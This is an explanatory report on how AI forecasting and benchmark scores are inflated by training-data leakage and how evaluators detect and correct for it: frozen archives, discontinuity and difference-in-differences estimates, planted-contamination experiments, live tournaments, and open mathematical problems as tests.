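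Four models answered 300 questions under three conditions. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with search filtered by both date and content, and 72 with search filtered by date alone. Removing the content filter raised the other three models' scores by 13 to 15 points. All 27 model configurations in the main benchmark scored within 11 points of each other, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model.

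Leakage accounts for only part of that difference. The content filter discarded almost 60% of the results, including harmless ones such as schedules of future events. Removing pages can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it would have been at the time. If an article originally predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the article, so the model never receives evidence that would have misled it.

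In an audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still contained later facts. The share of questions affected is higher because a model reads several results per question. With four searches of five results each, and about 40% of results passing the filter, the model reads about eight. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one among the eight would be 1 − 0.9863⁸, or about 10%. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, so the true share of questions with a leak is likely lower than 10%, but still well above 1.37%.

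### A frozen archive of Reddit

An evaluator can avoid live search altogether by giving the model a fixed collection of old documents. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, built one from public posts on Reddit, where people discuss news as it happens. It works as follows:

1. Ye and colleagues took monthly archives of 20 Reddit forums, from January 2024 to January 2026.
2. They removed deleted posts, very short ones, and those with few votes or comments. This left 220,943 posts and about 18 million comments, each with its exact time of creation. Nothing in the collection changes after that.
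3. They chose questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had already resolved. The simulated date is the day before the market closed, or January 31, 2026 if the market closed after the archive ends.
4. The model searches the archive, and the database returns only posts created before the simulated date. The same rule applies when the model opens a comment thread or an author's history, and the model cannot change the date.
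5. After up to three rounds of searching, the model gives a probability. Ye and colleagues compare it with the outcome and with the market's price on the simulated date.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. The largest relative improvement was Qwen3-32B's, from 0.234 to 0.179. The archive worsened forecasts on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models usually predicted that outcome without the archive, but with it they treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence that the song would.

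This is a much stronger barrier than a date filter on the open web, because the time of a Reddit post is reliable and a website can't rewrite the stored copy. Two small leaks remain. A post needs a minimum number of votes and comments to be included, and those come after it is written, so a post that turned out to be right may have qualified because of votes cast after the event. The search also ranks posts using a recent language model, which could have learned later associations, such as the one between Wuhan and virology.

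The larger gap is that the model may remember later events from its training. The abstract describes both retrieval and memory as closed off, but elsewhere Ye and colleagues explain that the archive deals only with retrieval. For memory, they rely on instructing the model to use only what people could have known at the time. This probably did little harm in their experiments, because all nine models are older than the period they tested.

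The archive works less well for newer models, though. Claude Fable 5.2 has a June 2026 cutoff, so a clean test would need markets that resolved after that month. By then the newest post in the archive would be at least five months old, and the model's weights would contain more recent news than the archive. Someone has to keep extending the archive, and each model with a later cutoff makes more of it useless for clean forecasts. The search results that Tao and colleagues saved have the same limit, and researchers can use them to score a model only on sets of questions that opened after its release. Saving results while questions are open also preserves the search engine's original ranking, but nobody can do this retroactively for 2024.

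### Questions that give away their answers

Even if a model has forgotten everything after the simulated date and has a perfect archive, the choice of question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 might include it in a backtest because the outcome was known by then. But the Queen would have turned 100 in April 2026, so the only outcome anyone could have known in 2025 was "no". A model that knows the year of the test can deduce this without knowing anything about her health. Hiding the test date from the model would remove this clue, which is another reason to care whether an interface supplies the date.

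Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only once an evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers. That rule would have excluded this question until April 2026. The question now passes, but it is useless for testing a current model because the training data contains many reports that she died in 2022.

Ma and colleagues warn that a question written after the event may also give away the answer, through its phrasing or the order of its answer options. Another problem is that the recorded date of an outcome can be too late, so the model may be able to find the answer by searching. For one of their questions, about Monaco, a race report containing the answer was dated the last day on which the model could search. They kept the question, reasoning that removing questions after seeing the models' answers would change the test.

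Evaluators can also distort a backtest by choosing questions according to their outcomes, even if no single question reveals its outcome. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit had discussed, so they had a language model score how strongly the archive supported each known outcome, and kept only markets with strong support. A real forecaster can't select questions this way. Strong evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer, so favoring questions where it points to the right answer makes searching look more useful than it is.

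They also balanced the outcomes. About 83% of the resolved markets ended in "no", but the final set has 106 that ended in "yes" and 110 that ended in "no". A forecaster who always gave "yes" a probability of 0.17, about its rate in the original markets, would have a Brier score of 0.14 on those markets and 0.35 on the balanced set. Balancing prevents a model from doing well by always answering "no", but it also penalizes a model whose forecasts correctly reflect that most of the things people bet on don't happen.

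## Estimating how much leakage has inflated a score

Some later information gets past all of these barriers, so it would be useful to estimate how much leakage has raised a score and correct for it. The backtest's results alone can't provide this estimate, because they fit any split between leakage and real performance equally well. Zhang and Stadie, who proved this, instead use the training cutoff date and the scores of a second model that cannot have learned the answers.

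Both methods estimate the inflation *B*, the average amount by which leakage lowers a model's Brier score on questions from before its cutoff. Adding *B* to the measured score corrects it. Where higher scores are better, as with the share of coding problems solved, the evaluator subtracts *B* instead.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

A model's honest score should change gradually over time, whereas its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the score suddenly gets worse exactly there, leakage is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The jump is

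*J* = *m*(0⁺) − *m*(0⁻)

where *m*(0⁻) is the average Brier score just before the cutoff and *m*(0⁺) the average just after it, for questions of similar difficulty.

Suppose a model has a training cutoff of June 30. The evaluator fits one line to the model's scores on questions decided before that date and another to its scores on questions decided after it. If the first line reaches 0.17 at the cutoff and the second starts at 0.20, the jump is 0.03.

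The key assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly on that date. If a forecasting website started asking harder questions on July 1, there would be a jump even without leakage. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the calculation at placebo dates, when no cutoff occurred and there should be no jump.

The jump measures leakage only on questions from just before the cutoff, where training data is thinnest, so it probably understates leakage on older questions. Some July outcomes were also practically settled in June, which raises the score just after the cutoff even without leakage. To correct the whole score, the evaluator has to guess how performance without leakage would have varied across all the older questions. When Zhang and Stadie tried this for GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot on LiveCodeBench, the corrections ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 percentage points, depending on the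 curve and the period they fitted.

More data helps less than one might expect. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2017) points out that regression discontinuity assumes a larger sample lets the analyst look closer to the threshold. When the threshold is a date, analysts can often enlarge the sample only by including data further from it, where gradual changes matter more.

### Subtracting an older model's change

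The second method, difference-in-differences, uses an older model as a control. If Δ is a model's average Brier score after the cutoff minus its average before it, then

*B* = Δtarget − Δcontrol

Suppose the model with the June cutoff averages 0.15 on older questions and 0.21 on newer ones, so its score worsens by 0.06. An older model, whose cutoff precedes all the questions, averages 0.22 and 0.24, so its score worsens by 0.02. The estimated inflation is the difference, 0.04, which makes the June model's corrected score on the older questions 0.19. The older model can be weaker overall, because the estimate uses only the change in each model's score.

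The method assumes that without leakage both models would have worsened by the same amount. This is a strong assumption because every question dates from long after the older model's cutoff, so that model may have little recent knowledge to lose between the two periods. If so, the method counts the newer model's loss of recent knowledge as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie show the problem with Qwen3.5-35B. They estimated inflation of 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose cutoff is September 2021. Neither estimate was statistically significant. They had chosen GPT-5 beforehand because its pattern of scores on clean questions was closer to Qwen's than the other candidate's was.

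The target's and control's scores should move in parallel over a period that is clean for both, so it is useful to check that they do. Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 failed this check, because Qwen3.5's score worsened relative to GPT-5's by about 0.015 a month. That drift would tend to raise the leakage estimate, so it can't explain why the estimate was not significant.

Evaluators can also combine the two methods by subtracting the control's jump at the target's cutoff from the target's jump. The control can then have leakage too, as long as that leakage doesn't change abruptly on the same date, so newer models can serve as controls as well as older ones.

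### Why partial memory is worth so much

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome *Y*:

*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*honest + *wY*

The weight *w* is 0 if the model remembers nothing and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error. The Brier score squares the error, so if *b*₀ is the honest score, leakage lowers it by

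*L* = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*)

For an event that happened and that the model would honestly have given a probability of 0.4:

| Weight *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

A forecast that moves halfway to certainty therefore gets three quarters of the full gain. If an instruction to forget cut the weight from 1 to 0.5, it would remove only a quarter of the inflation, which may help explain why such instructions change backtest scores so little.

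The gain also depends on *b*₀. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the score would have been 0.01, and leakage could have lowered it by at most 0.01. Inflation should therefore be concentrated on outcomes that the model would have thought unlikely without leakage. Two backtests with the same proportion of leaked questions can therefore be inflated by very different amounts.

Coding scores behave differently because they involve no squaring. If a model has probability *p*₀ of solving a problem without memorization and probability *w* of reproducing a memorized solution, leakage raises its success rate by *w*(1 − *p*₀), so halving *w* halves the gain.

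The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast toward the truth, but an early news report that turned out to be wrong could move it away. The two estimation methods don't need this assumption because they measure the net effect.

### Testing the methods on planted leakage

To see how inflation grows with exposure, Zhang and Stadie first reanalyzed pairs of models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch on the same web text for *Hubble*. For one model in each pair, they inserted benchmark questions with their answers, choosing at random which items to insert and how often. All the inserted text made up only 0.016% of the larger training set.

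For models with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Stadie found that one copy of an item raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average across four benchmarks. Four copies raised it by 7.5 points, 16 by 20.7 and 256 by 40.3. These benchmarks have no dates, though, so they can't show whether a method can separate leakage from recency.

Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of the Qwen3.5-35B base model, each on 95 million tokens. The text included news-style documents about forecasting questions decided before April 2026, which served as the cutoff. One model's documents stated the outcomes. The other model had the same documents with the outcomes removed, so it gained background knowledge without the answers. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each of 988 questions to have 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of these documents.

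The twin that had seen outcomes did no better than the other on questions with no documents (a difference of −0.003). Its Brier score was better by about 0.01 with one copy of a document, 0.04 with 16 copies and 0.063 with 64. At 64 copies, the inflation grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this concentration on harder questions, but overestimated the inflation on the hardest ones.

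The formula also seems to fit light exposure poorly. Zhang and Stadie used how far the forecasts moved to estimate a weight of 0.24 for one copy and 0.42 for 64 copies. With those weights, one copy should have produced nearly two thirds of the gain from 64 copies, but it produced about a sixth.

The jump method detected the planted leakage. With a window of 90 days on either side of the cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the twin trained on outcomes and 0.012 for the other twin. A placebo date 120 days earlier gave −0.014. The twin trained without outcomes had gained real background knowledge, improving on the base model by 0.036 on the topics in its documents, but this created no clear jump.

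The methods were much worse at measuring the leakage. The true inflation averaged 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. Difference-in-differences was no more accurate, even with a nearly ideal control. One twin's score worsened by 0.053 across the cutoff and the other's by 0.001, so the method estimated the inflation at 0.052.

The main reason is that 83% of the outcomes stated in the planted documents were "no", so the model learned to lean toward "no" on every question. This did little harm on the older questions but worsened its score on the newer ones by 0.028, because more of those ended in "yes". With either method, an evaluator can't tell whether leakage improved the score before the cutoff or worsened the score after it. Adding 0.052 to this model's score would have overcorrected by a factor of two. Zhang and Stadie suspect that the lean would be weaker with ordinary web text.

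Neither set of models went through normal post-training after the leak, and post-training may change how much a leak inflates scores. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of two benchmarks into the first 2 billion of 25 billion training tokens. By the end of training, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on uncontaminated data, the advantage returned and exceeded 2 points in nearly every case. The gaps are small and the margins of error ignore variation between training runs, but the results suggest that testing a base model can miss leakage that later inflates the post-trained model's score.

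### What the methods found in deployed models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in four current models' scores on forecasting questions, subtracting the jumps in MiniMax-M3's and Claude Opus 4.7's scores. The last column gives the smallest jump each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Model | Cutoff | Jump (95% interval) | Detectable jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
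| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |

None of the jumps is significant, but three of the four tests could easily have missed inflation of 0.063, the amount that 64 planted documents per question produced in the twins. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) argue more generally in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that a finding of no contamination means little unless the evaluator also reports how much the test could have detected.

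Difference-in-differences tests with GPT-5 as the control also found no significant leakage in five models, but they could reliably detect only inflation of at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the test. They also split the questions at July 2025 for every model, although Qwen3.5's training cutoff is some time in 2026 and MiniMax-M3's is January 2026. For those two models, leakage probably affected questions on both sides of the split, and any inflation that was equal on both sides would have canceled out.

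Only one test detected leakage on forecasting questions, and it used a better control. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the outcomes were known, so these cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with such forecasts from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1, and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). They suggest that the test in the table gave a smaller result partly because its two control models, which have January 2026 cutoffs, may have memorized the same autumn outcomes. Subtracting their scores would then hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage.

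This is fairly good evidence of leakage, and it also helps in judging whether GPT-5.5's training data ran past its published cutoff. When Zhang and Stadie moved the assumed cutoff 60 days later, the jump fell to 0.005, close to the 0.007 they would expect if leakage stopped in early December. If the model had learned many outcomes from December and January, the jump at the later date should have been large.

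The size of the effect is much less certain. Only 60 questions came from the 90 days before the cutoff. Questions from the same website and month count as one group, so the interval is based on about a dozen groups at most. Jumps at placebo dates reached 0.048, and one of them, for GPT-5.5 itself in April 2026, was statistically significant. The twin experiment also showed that a jump can be twice the true inflation. Zhang and Stadie sensibly don't turn the 0.078 into a corrected score.

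On LiveCodeBench, they found that the share of problems solved dropped suddenly at two older models' own cutoffs. It fell by 9.0 percentage points for GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot at its October 2023 cutoff, and by 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff, after subtracting the change in models with 2025 cutoffs. Neither model had a significant sudden change at the five other dates tested. After adjusting for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's drop remained significant, but Claude's became borderline.

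Four newer models with 2024 cutoffs showed no clear sign of leakage. GPT-5's result was a statistically significant −11.9 points. Helpful leakage can't produce a negative result, so GPT-5 and the control models must have responded differently to the later problems for some other reason. Such a difference could in principle also explain the two positive results, but a general difference between the models would probably have produced jumps at other dates too.

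### Rewording and planting test items

Comparing a model's scores on the original items and on reworded ones misses most of the inflation caused by leakage. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four models on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The models' accuracy rose by 25 points on those problems and by 19 points on paraphrases that were not in their training data, so comparing the two versions would reveal only 6 points of the inflation. Opoku and Banahene estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the inflation, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%.

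A developer could get a better estimate by deliberately planting some test items in the training data. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) use the planted items to learn how a model behaves on text it has memorized, then estimate the probability that it memorized each remaining item. A second model estimates how likely the first model would have been to answer each item correctly without memorizing it, and the corrected score relies on that estimate for items the first model probably memorized.

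Simulations with the Hubble models applied the correction to 500-question tests in which 30% of the items had leaked. When the training data contained 64 or 256 copies of each leaked item, the correction reduced the typical error in the score from 13.1 points to 1.8. With one copy, it increased the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. It also did much worse when the leaked items were the hardest ones.

Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the estimate of memorization, so the method takes a developer little effort. But outsiders can't do it, and the developer would have to plant items again for each newly trained model. The method also suits benchmark questions better than forecasts, because a model usually learns an election result from thousands of differently worded articles rather than from copies of one test item.

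### What frequent retraining changes

Difference-in-differences most needs older models that match the current one closely, and frequent retraining provides better matches. Without them, the estimates can be unreliable. When Xiao and Cheng compared 69 models according to whether each could have seen a benchmark, the clean ones were a few old, weak models. On one benchmark, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the items. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, so the clean and exposed models had similar abilities.

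But a recent control is clean only for questions published after its own cutoff. If Claude Fable 5 is the control for Claude Fable 5.1, the older questions must come from between their cutoffs, from February to June 2026. At LiveCodeBench's rate of 44 problems a month, that is 220 problems, and on the day Fable 5.1 was released, another 91 would have been available from after its cutoff. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the problems, the comparison could reliably detect inflation only if it were about 16 points or more. By the time Fable 5.2 came out in November, that minimum would have fallen only to about 12 points, still more than the jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An older control would allow more questions, but it would be a worse match.

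The jump method doesn't need a clean control, but when cutoffs are only months apart, a control's own cutoff often falls inside the period under study, as in the first GPT-5.5 test. Imprecise cutoffs are also a bigger problem, because if a model's knowledge of outcomes declines gradually over three months, as GPT-6 Astra's might, there may be no sudden jump to find.

These corrections also can't make up for a shortage of clean questions. In the invented example, the corrected score was 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. But the 0.04 was calculated by subtracting 0.15, so the 0.15 cancels, leaving 0.21 − 0.02. The corrected score is therefore just the model's clean score adjusted for how the control's score changed, and the model's leaked answers don't affect it. If the clean score is based on very few questions, the corrected score will usually be imprecise too.

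More cutoffs help most with estimating the average inflation across many models. If ten models' jumps each have a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent, the average jump has a standard error of about 0.01. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, because models with nearby cutoffs would answer many of the same questions. The average could show whether backtests of current models are generally inflated by something like 0.03, but not how much to correct any one model's score.

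## Questions whose answers do not yet exist

In a prospective test, the evaluator asks a question whose answer nobody knows yet, records the model's answer, and checks it once the outcome is known. The training data can't contain the right answer, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model remembers or know its exact training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard for testing forecasters, but they consider it impractical for rapid evaluation because outcomes can take months or years to arrive.

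### From question to score

ForecastBench is the best-known test of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines how it works, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructs the scoring from its public code. Each round has four steps:

1. The Institute compiles 500 questions about the future. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program writes the other half, called dataset questions, from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics.
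2. The Institute records the current price of each market question. Forecasters can see it.
3. Ten days later, forecasters submit their probabilities. A dataset question can ask for up to eight, for different dates.
4. As outcomes become known, a program scores the forecasts.

Some rounds are harder than others, so ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the market. If *p* is the forecast, *c* the market price on the day forecasts are due, and *Y* the outcome (0 or 1), the adjusted score *a* is the average of

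(*p* − *Y*)² − (*c* − *Y*)²

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts it to an index on which higher is better:

*index* = 100 × (1 − √(*a* + *C*))

Here *C* is the market's average Brier score over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Always answering 50% gives an index of about 50. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had an adjusted score of −0.0173 and therefore an index of 75.6.

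### AI systems against people

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data show no clear difference. On market questions alone, it ranked slightly higher than they did.

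The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is partly an extrapolation, and that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but both points are fair, and the Institute itself warns that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The index makes this harder to see. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because the market had done worse on the questions added since.

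The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment replies in *Not So Fast* that another one-off round would only produce a newer result that would go out of date in turn.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems ("bots") more directly, in tournaments where both answer the same questions in the same week. In its spring 2026 season, from January 7 to April 15, a question opened to the bots every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters answered a random sample of the questions and had three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

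It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it had picked by their results on the other questions. For a question whose answer turned out to be yes, the score is

100 × ln(*p*bots / *p*professionals)

The results for six seasons are in Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score | Significant lead for professionals? |
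| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. In summer 2026 they gave about 0.3% more. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, since nobody had to adjust for different questions. However, the 95% interval for the spring ran from −4.9 to 2.4.

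Both results come from specialized systems rather than plain models. Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own, most of which ran different models with the same standard prompt. The best of these used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialized systems. Outside entrants could also switch to a newer model halfway through the season, so their scores can't be attributed to a single model snapshot. Metaculus kept its own bots fixed, which makes them more useful for judging a particular model.

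### Copying the price

In a live test, the model cannot see the outcome, but it may still see other people's forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models both with and without the market price in the prompt. Their median index on market questions is 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, calculates that a forecaster who repeated the market price in the prompt would score 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better, after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh on the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Cassi's system and the superforecasters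 come closest to beating the newer price. Each beats it when tested alone, and the correction for 527 tests is arguably too strict for them because both had attracted public attention before Dominus did the analysis.

A model that copies market prices also copies their errors. Good Judgment gives an example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices shifted to imply that US interest rates would not rise further. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

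### Live evidence, later forecasts

Tao and colleagues built ForecastGym to show how a forecast changes when one part of the forecaster changes, such as the model or the search service. They save the search results while each question is open, but the models forecast from those results after the outcomes are known, so the test is not strictly prospective. To guard against models having seen the outcomes in training, ForecastGym ranks only models released before the questions opened.

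All 150 questions closed within two weeks, and 144 had settled by the time Tao and colleagues scored the forecasts. The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast before each event.

| Forecaster | With search results | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | 0.176 | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |

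Without the search results, all four models scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, and with them they still scored worse than the market. This is consistent with the near-parity found elsewhere, because this test used single models reading a fixed set of results and compared them with a market price rather than a panel of people.

Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash look for the cause wherever a forecast was much worse than the market's. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading evidence. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market gave a probability near 100% that sales would pass 50,000. Actual sales were 61,000. But the models also misread some evidence. All of them identified that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 ships in a week,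 yet three gave a probability of 43% to 60% that more than 225 would pass, against the market's 6%. The proportions are rough because the diagnosis comes from a model that had access to the outcomes.

### Scores that arrive late

Frequent retraining can't contaminate a forecast that an evaluator has already recorded. It can make the score less useful by the time it arrives.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the analysis of Metaculus's spring season, was published on September 2, 140 days after the season ended. In those 140 days OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and it released GPT-6 Astra the day after publication. The best fixed bot used GPT-5.1, which already had a successor when the season began.

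A live test of a released model also takes longer than a backtest whose forecasts cover the same length of time, because the wait starts at the model's release instead of its training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, this adds 126 days. If Claude Fable 5.1 made six-month forecasts on its release date, September 1, 2026, the outcomes would be known around March 1, 2027, nearly four months after Fable 5.2 replaced it.

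How much a delay in results matters depends on how fast models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) estimated that models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, a result that arrives six months late understates current models' performance by about 0.008. The best model then trailed the superforecasters by 0.020, so a six-month-old score would have considerably overstated the remaining gap.

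A developer could shorten the wait by entering a model before its release. ForecastBench accepts company submissions, including anonymous ones. The score would apply to the released model only if the developer didn't change the weights after submitting it.

### Shorter questions

The simplest remedy is to ask models about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench publishes preliminary results about ten days after a submission, once 225 dataset questions have resolved, and adds the model to its main leaderboard after 50 days. If Fable 5.1 had entered on its release day, it would have had a preliminary score by mid-September and joined the main leaderboard in late October, 19 days before its successor came out.

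But questions that close soon are not a fair sample of what people want forecast. When Tao and colleagues looked for questions closing within two weeks, more than 92% of the candidates on each of two prediction markets were about sports. Even with quotas for other subjects, 109 of their 150 questions were about sports or culture. On ordinary match results, the models were within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the gap came from the other questions, so a batch of only match results would have made the models look as good as the market.

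A short test also contains few independent events, which rewards gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on one evenly matched election. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks a winner and answers as if that candidate had a 90% chance scores either 0.01 or 0.81. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler tops the leaderboard half the time. Paleka and colleagues warn of this strategy. Tao and colleagues guard against it by taking at most one question per event, and Metaculus gives related questions less weight.

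### Scoring against later prices

An evaluator can score forecasts before the outcome is known if a market is still trading on the question. Suppose one model gave an event a probability of 0.3 and another gave it 0.6, and a month later the market price is 0.5. The squared errors against that price are (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 for the first model and (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01 for the second. If the price is the true chance at that point, each model's expected final Brier score is 0.25 higher than its interim score, so the difference between the interim scores, 0.03, equals the expected difference between the final ones. The interim scores are also less noisy, because they don't depend on whether the event happens.

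All this depends on the market price being accurate. If the market is wrong and the true chance is 0.35, the expected final scores are 0.23 and 0.29, and the interim ranking is backwards. Later prices tend to be more accurate. Over 3,175 settled questions that Dominus examined, the price had a Brier score of 0.077 on the due date, against 0.084 ten days earlier. Interim scoring is therefore reasonable for weak and middling forecasters. It can't show that a model has become more accurate than the market, because a model that correctly disagrees with the market loses points until the price is corrected.

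### Keeping old models in the test

An evaluator can score a model's recorded forecasts once the questions resolve, even if the model is no longer available. If it is still available, it can also answer new questions alongside its successor. In the second quarter of 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the clear winner among Metaculus's own bots. In spring 2026 it came fourth, with an average score of 8.5 against 11.3 for GPT-5.1, and the 95% intervals overlapped widely. The older model was still close to the best when given the same simple prompt, so a score for it that arrived late would still have been a fair guide to how well the newer models forecast.

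Over several model generations, an evaluator can learn whether models that forecast well two weeks ahead also forecast well a year ahead. This is the best remedy for long forecasts, but it doesn't give the newest model a one-year score any sooner.

Some questions never get an outcome. A forecast of what the economy will do if a certain party wins the next election can be scored only if that party wins. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Models that do well on the questions live tests can score may therefore not do as well on the conditional questions policymakers ask.

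### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Open mathematical problems also have no published answers, but evaluators only need a way to check the model's solution and don't have to wait for future events.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that as *n* grows, the largest possible number of pairs grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. A disproof has to cover arbitrarily large sets of points, so a single set is not enough. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

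The Jacobian conjecture is easier to check. It concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only polynomials, such as

*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

The determinant of this function's matrix of partial derivatives is 1 everywhere, and the function has a polynomial inverse, which turns (*u*, *v*) back into (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that a polynomial inverse exists whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant. One polynomial function with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's Fable model had produced such a function in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

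Both models could have read everything published on these problems without invalidating the test, because no solution was known. By contrast, an experiment that asks a model trained only on pre-1911 text to come up with general relativity fails if the training data includes even one later textbook. For unsolved problems, the evaluator can use the strongest model available, with all its training data and even a web connection. The evaluator only has to rule out a forgotten published solution.

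### Why there is no score for discovery

An open problem can serve as a test only until its solution is published. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture became public in May 2026, before the June cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, so the model may have seen it in training. Researchers can compare two models on the same open problem only if both try it at about the same time.

Open problems also have no fixed scale of difficulty. A problem may have stayed open because it is very hard or because few people tried it. A model may fail to find a counterexample because the conjecture is true, or fail to find a proof because the proof is out of anyone's reach. Expert judgment doesn't help much. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems that each have a million-dollar prize. Alexander cites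 this as one example of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

Announcements also leave out failures. To measure a success rate, an evaluator would have to publish a list of problems beforehand and count every attempt. A model that solved 3 of 200 problems would have a success rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. The next model would be tested on the remaining 197, which are probably harder on average because the easiest have been solved. If it also solved three, it might well be better than the first model.

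Twenty-five Fields medalists, including Tao, raise a different objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a proxy for understanding, which is the purpose of mathematics, and that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks. For example, anyone with a computer can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and confirm that the conjecture is false without understanding why.

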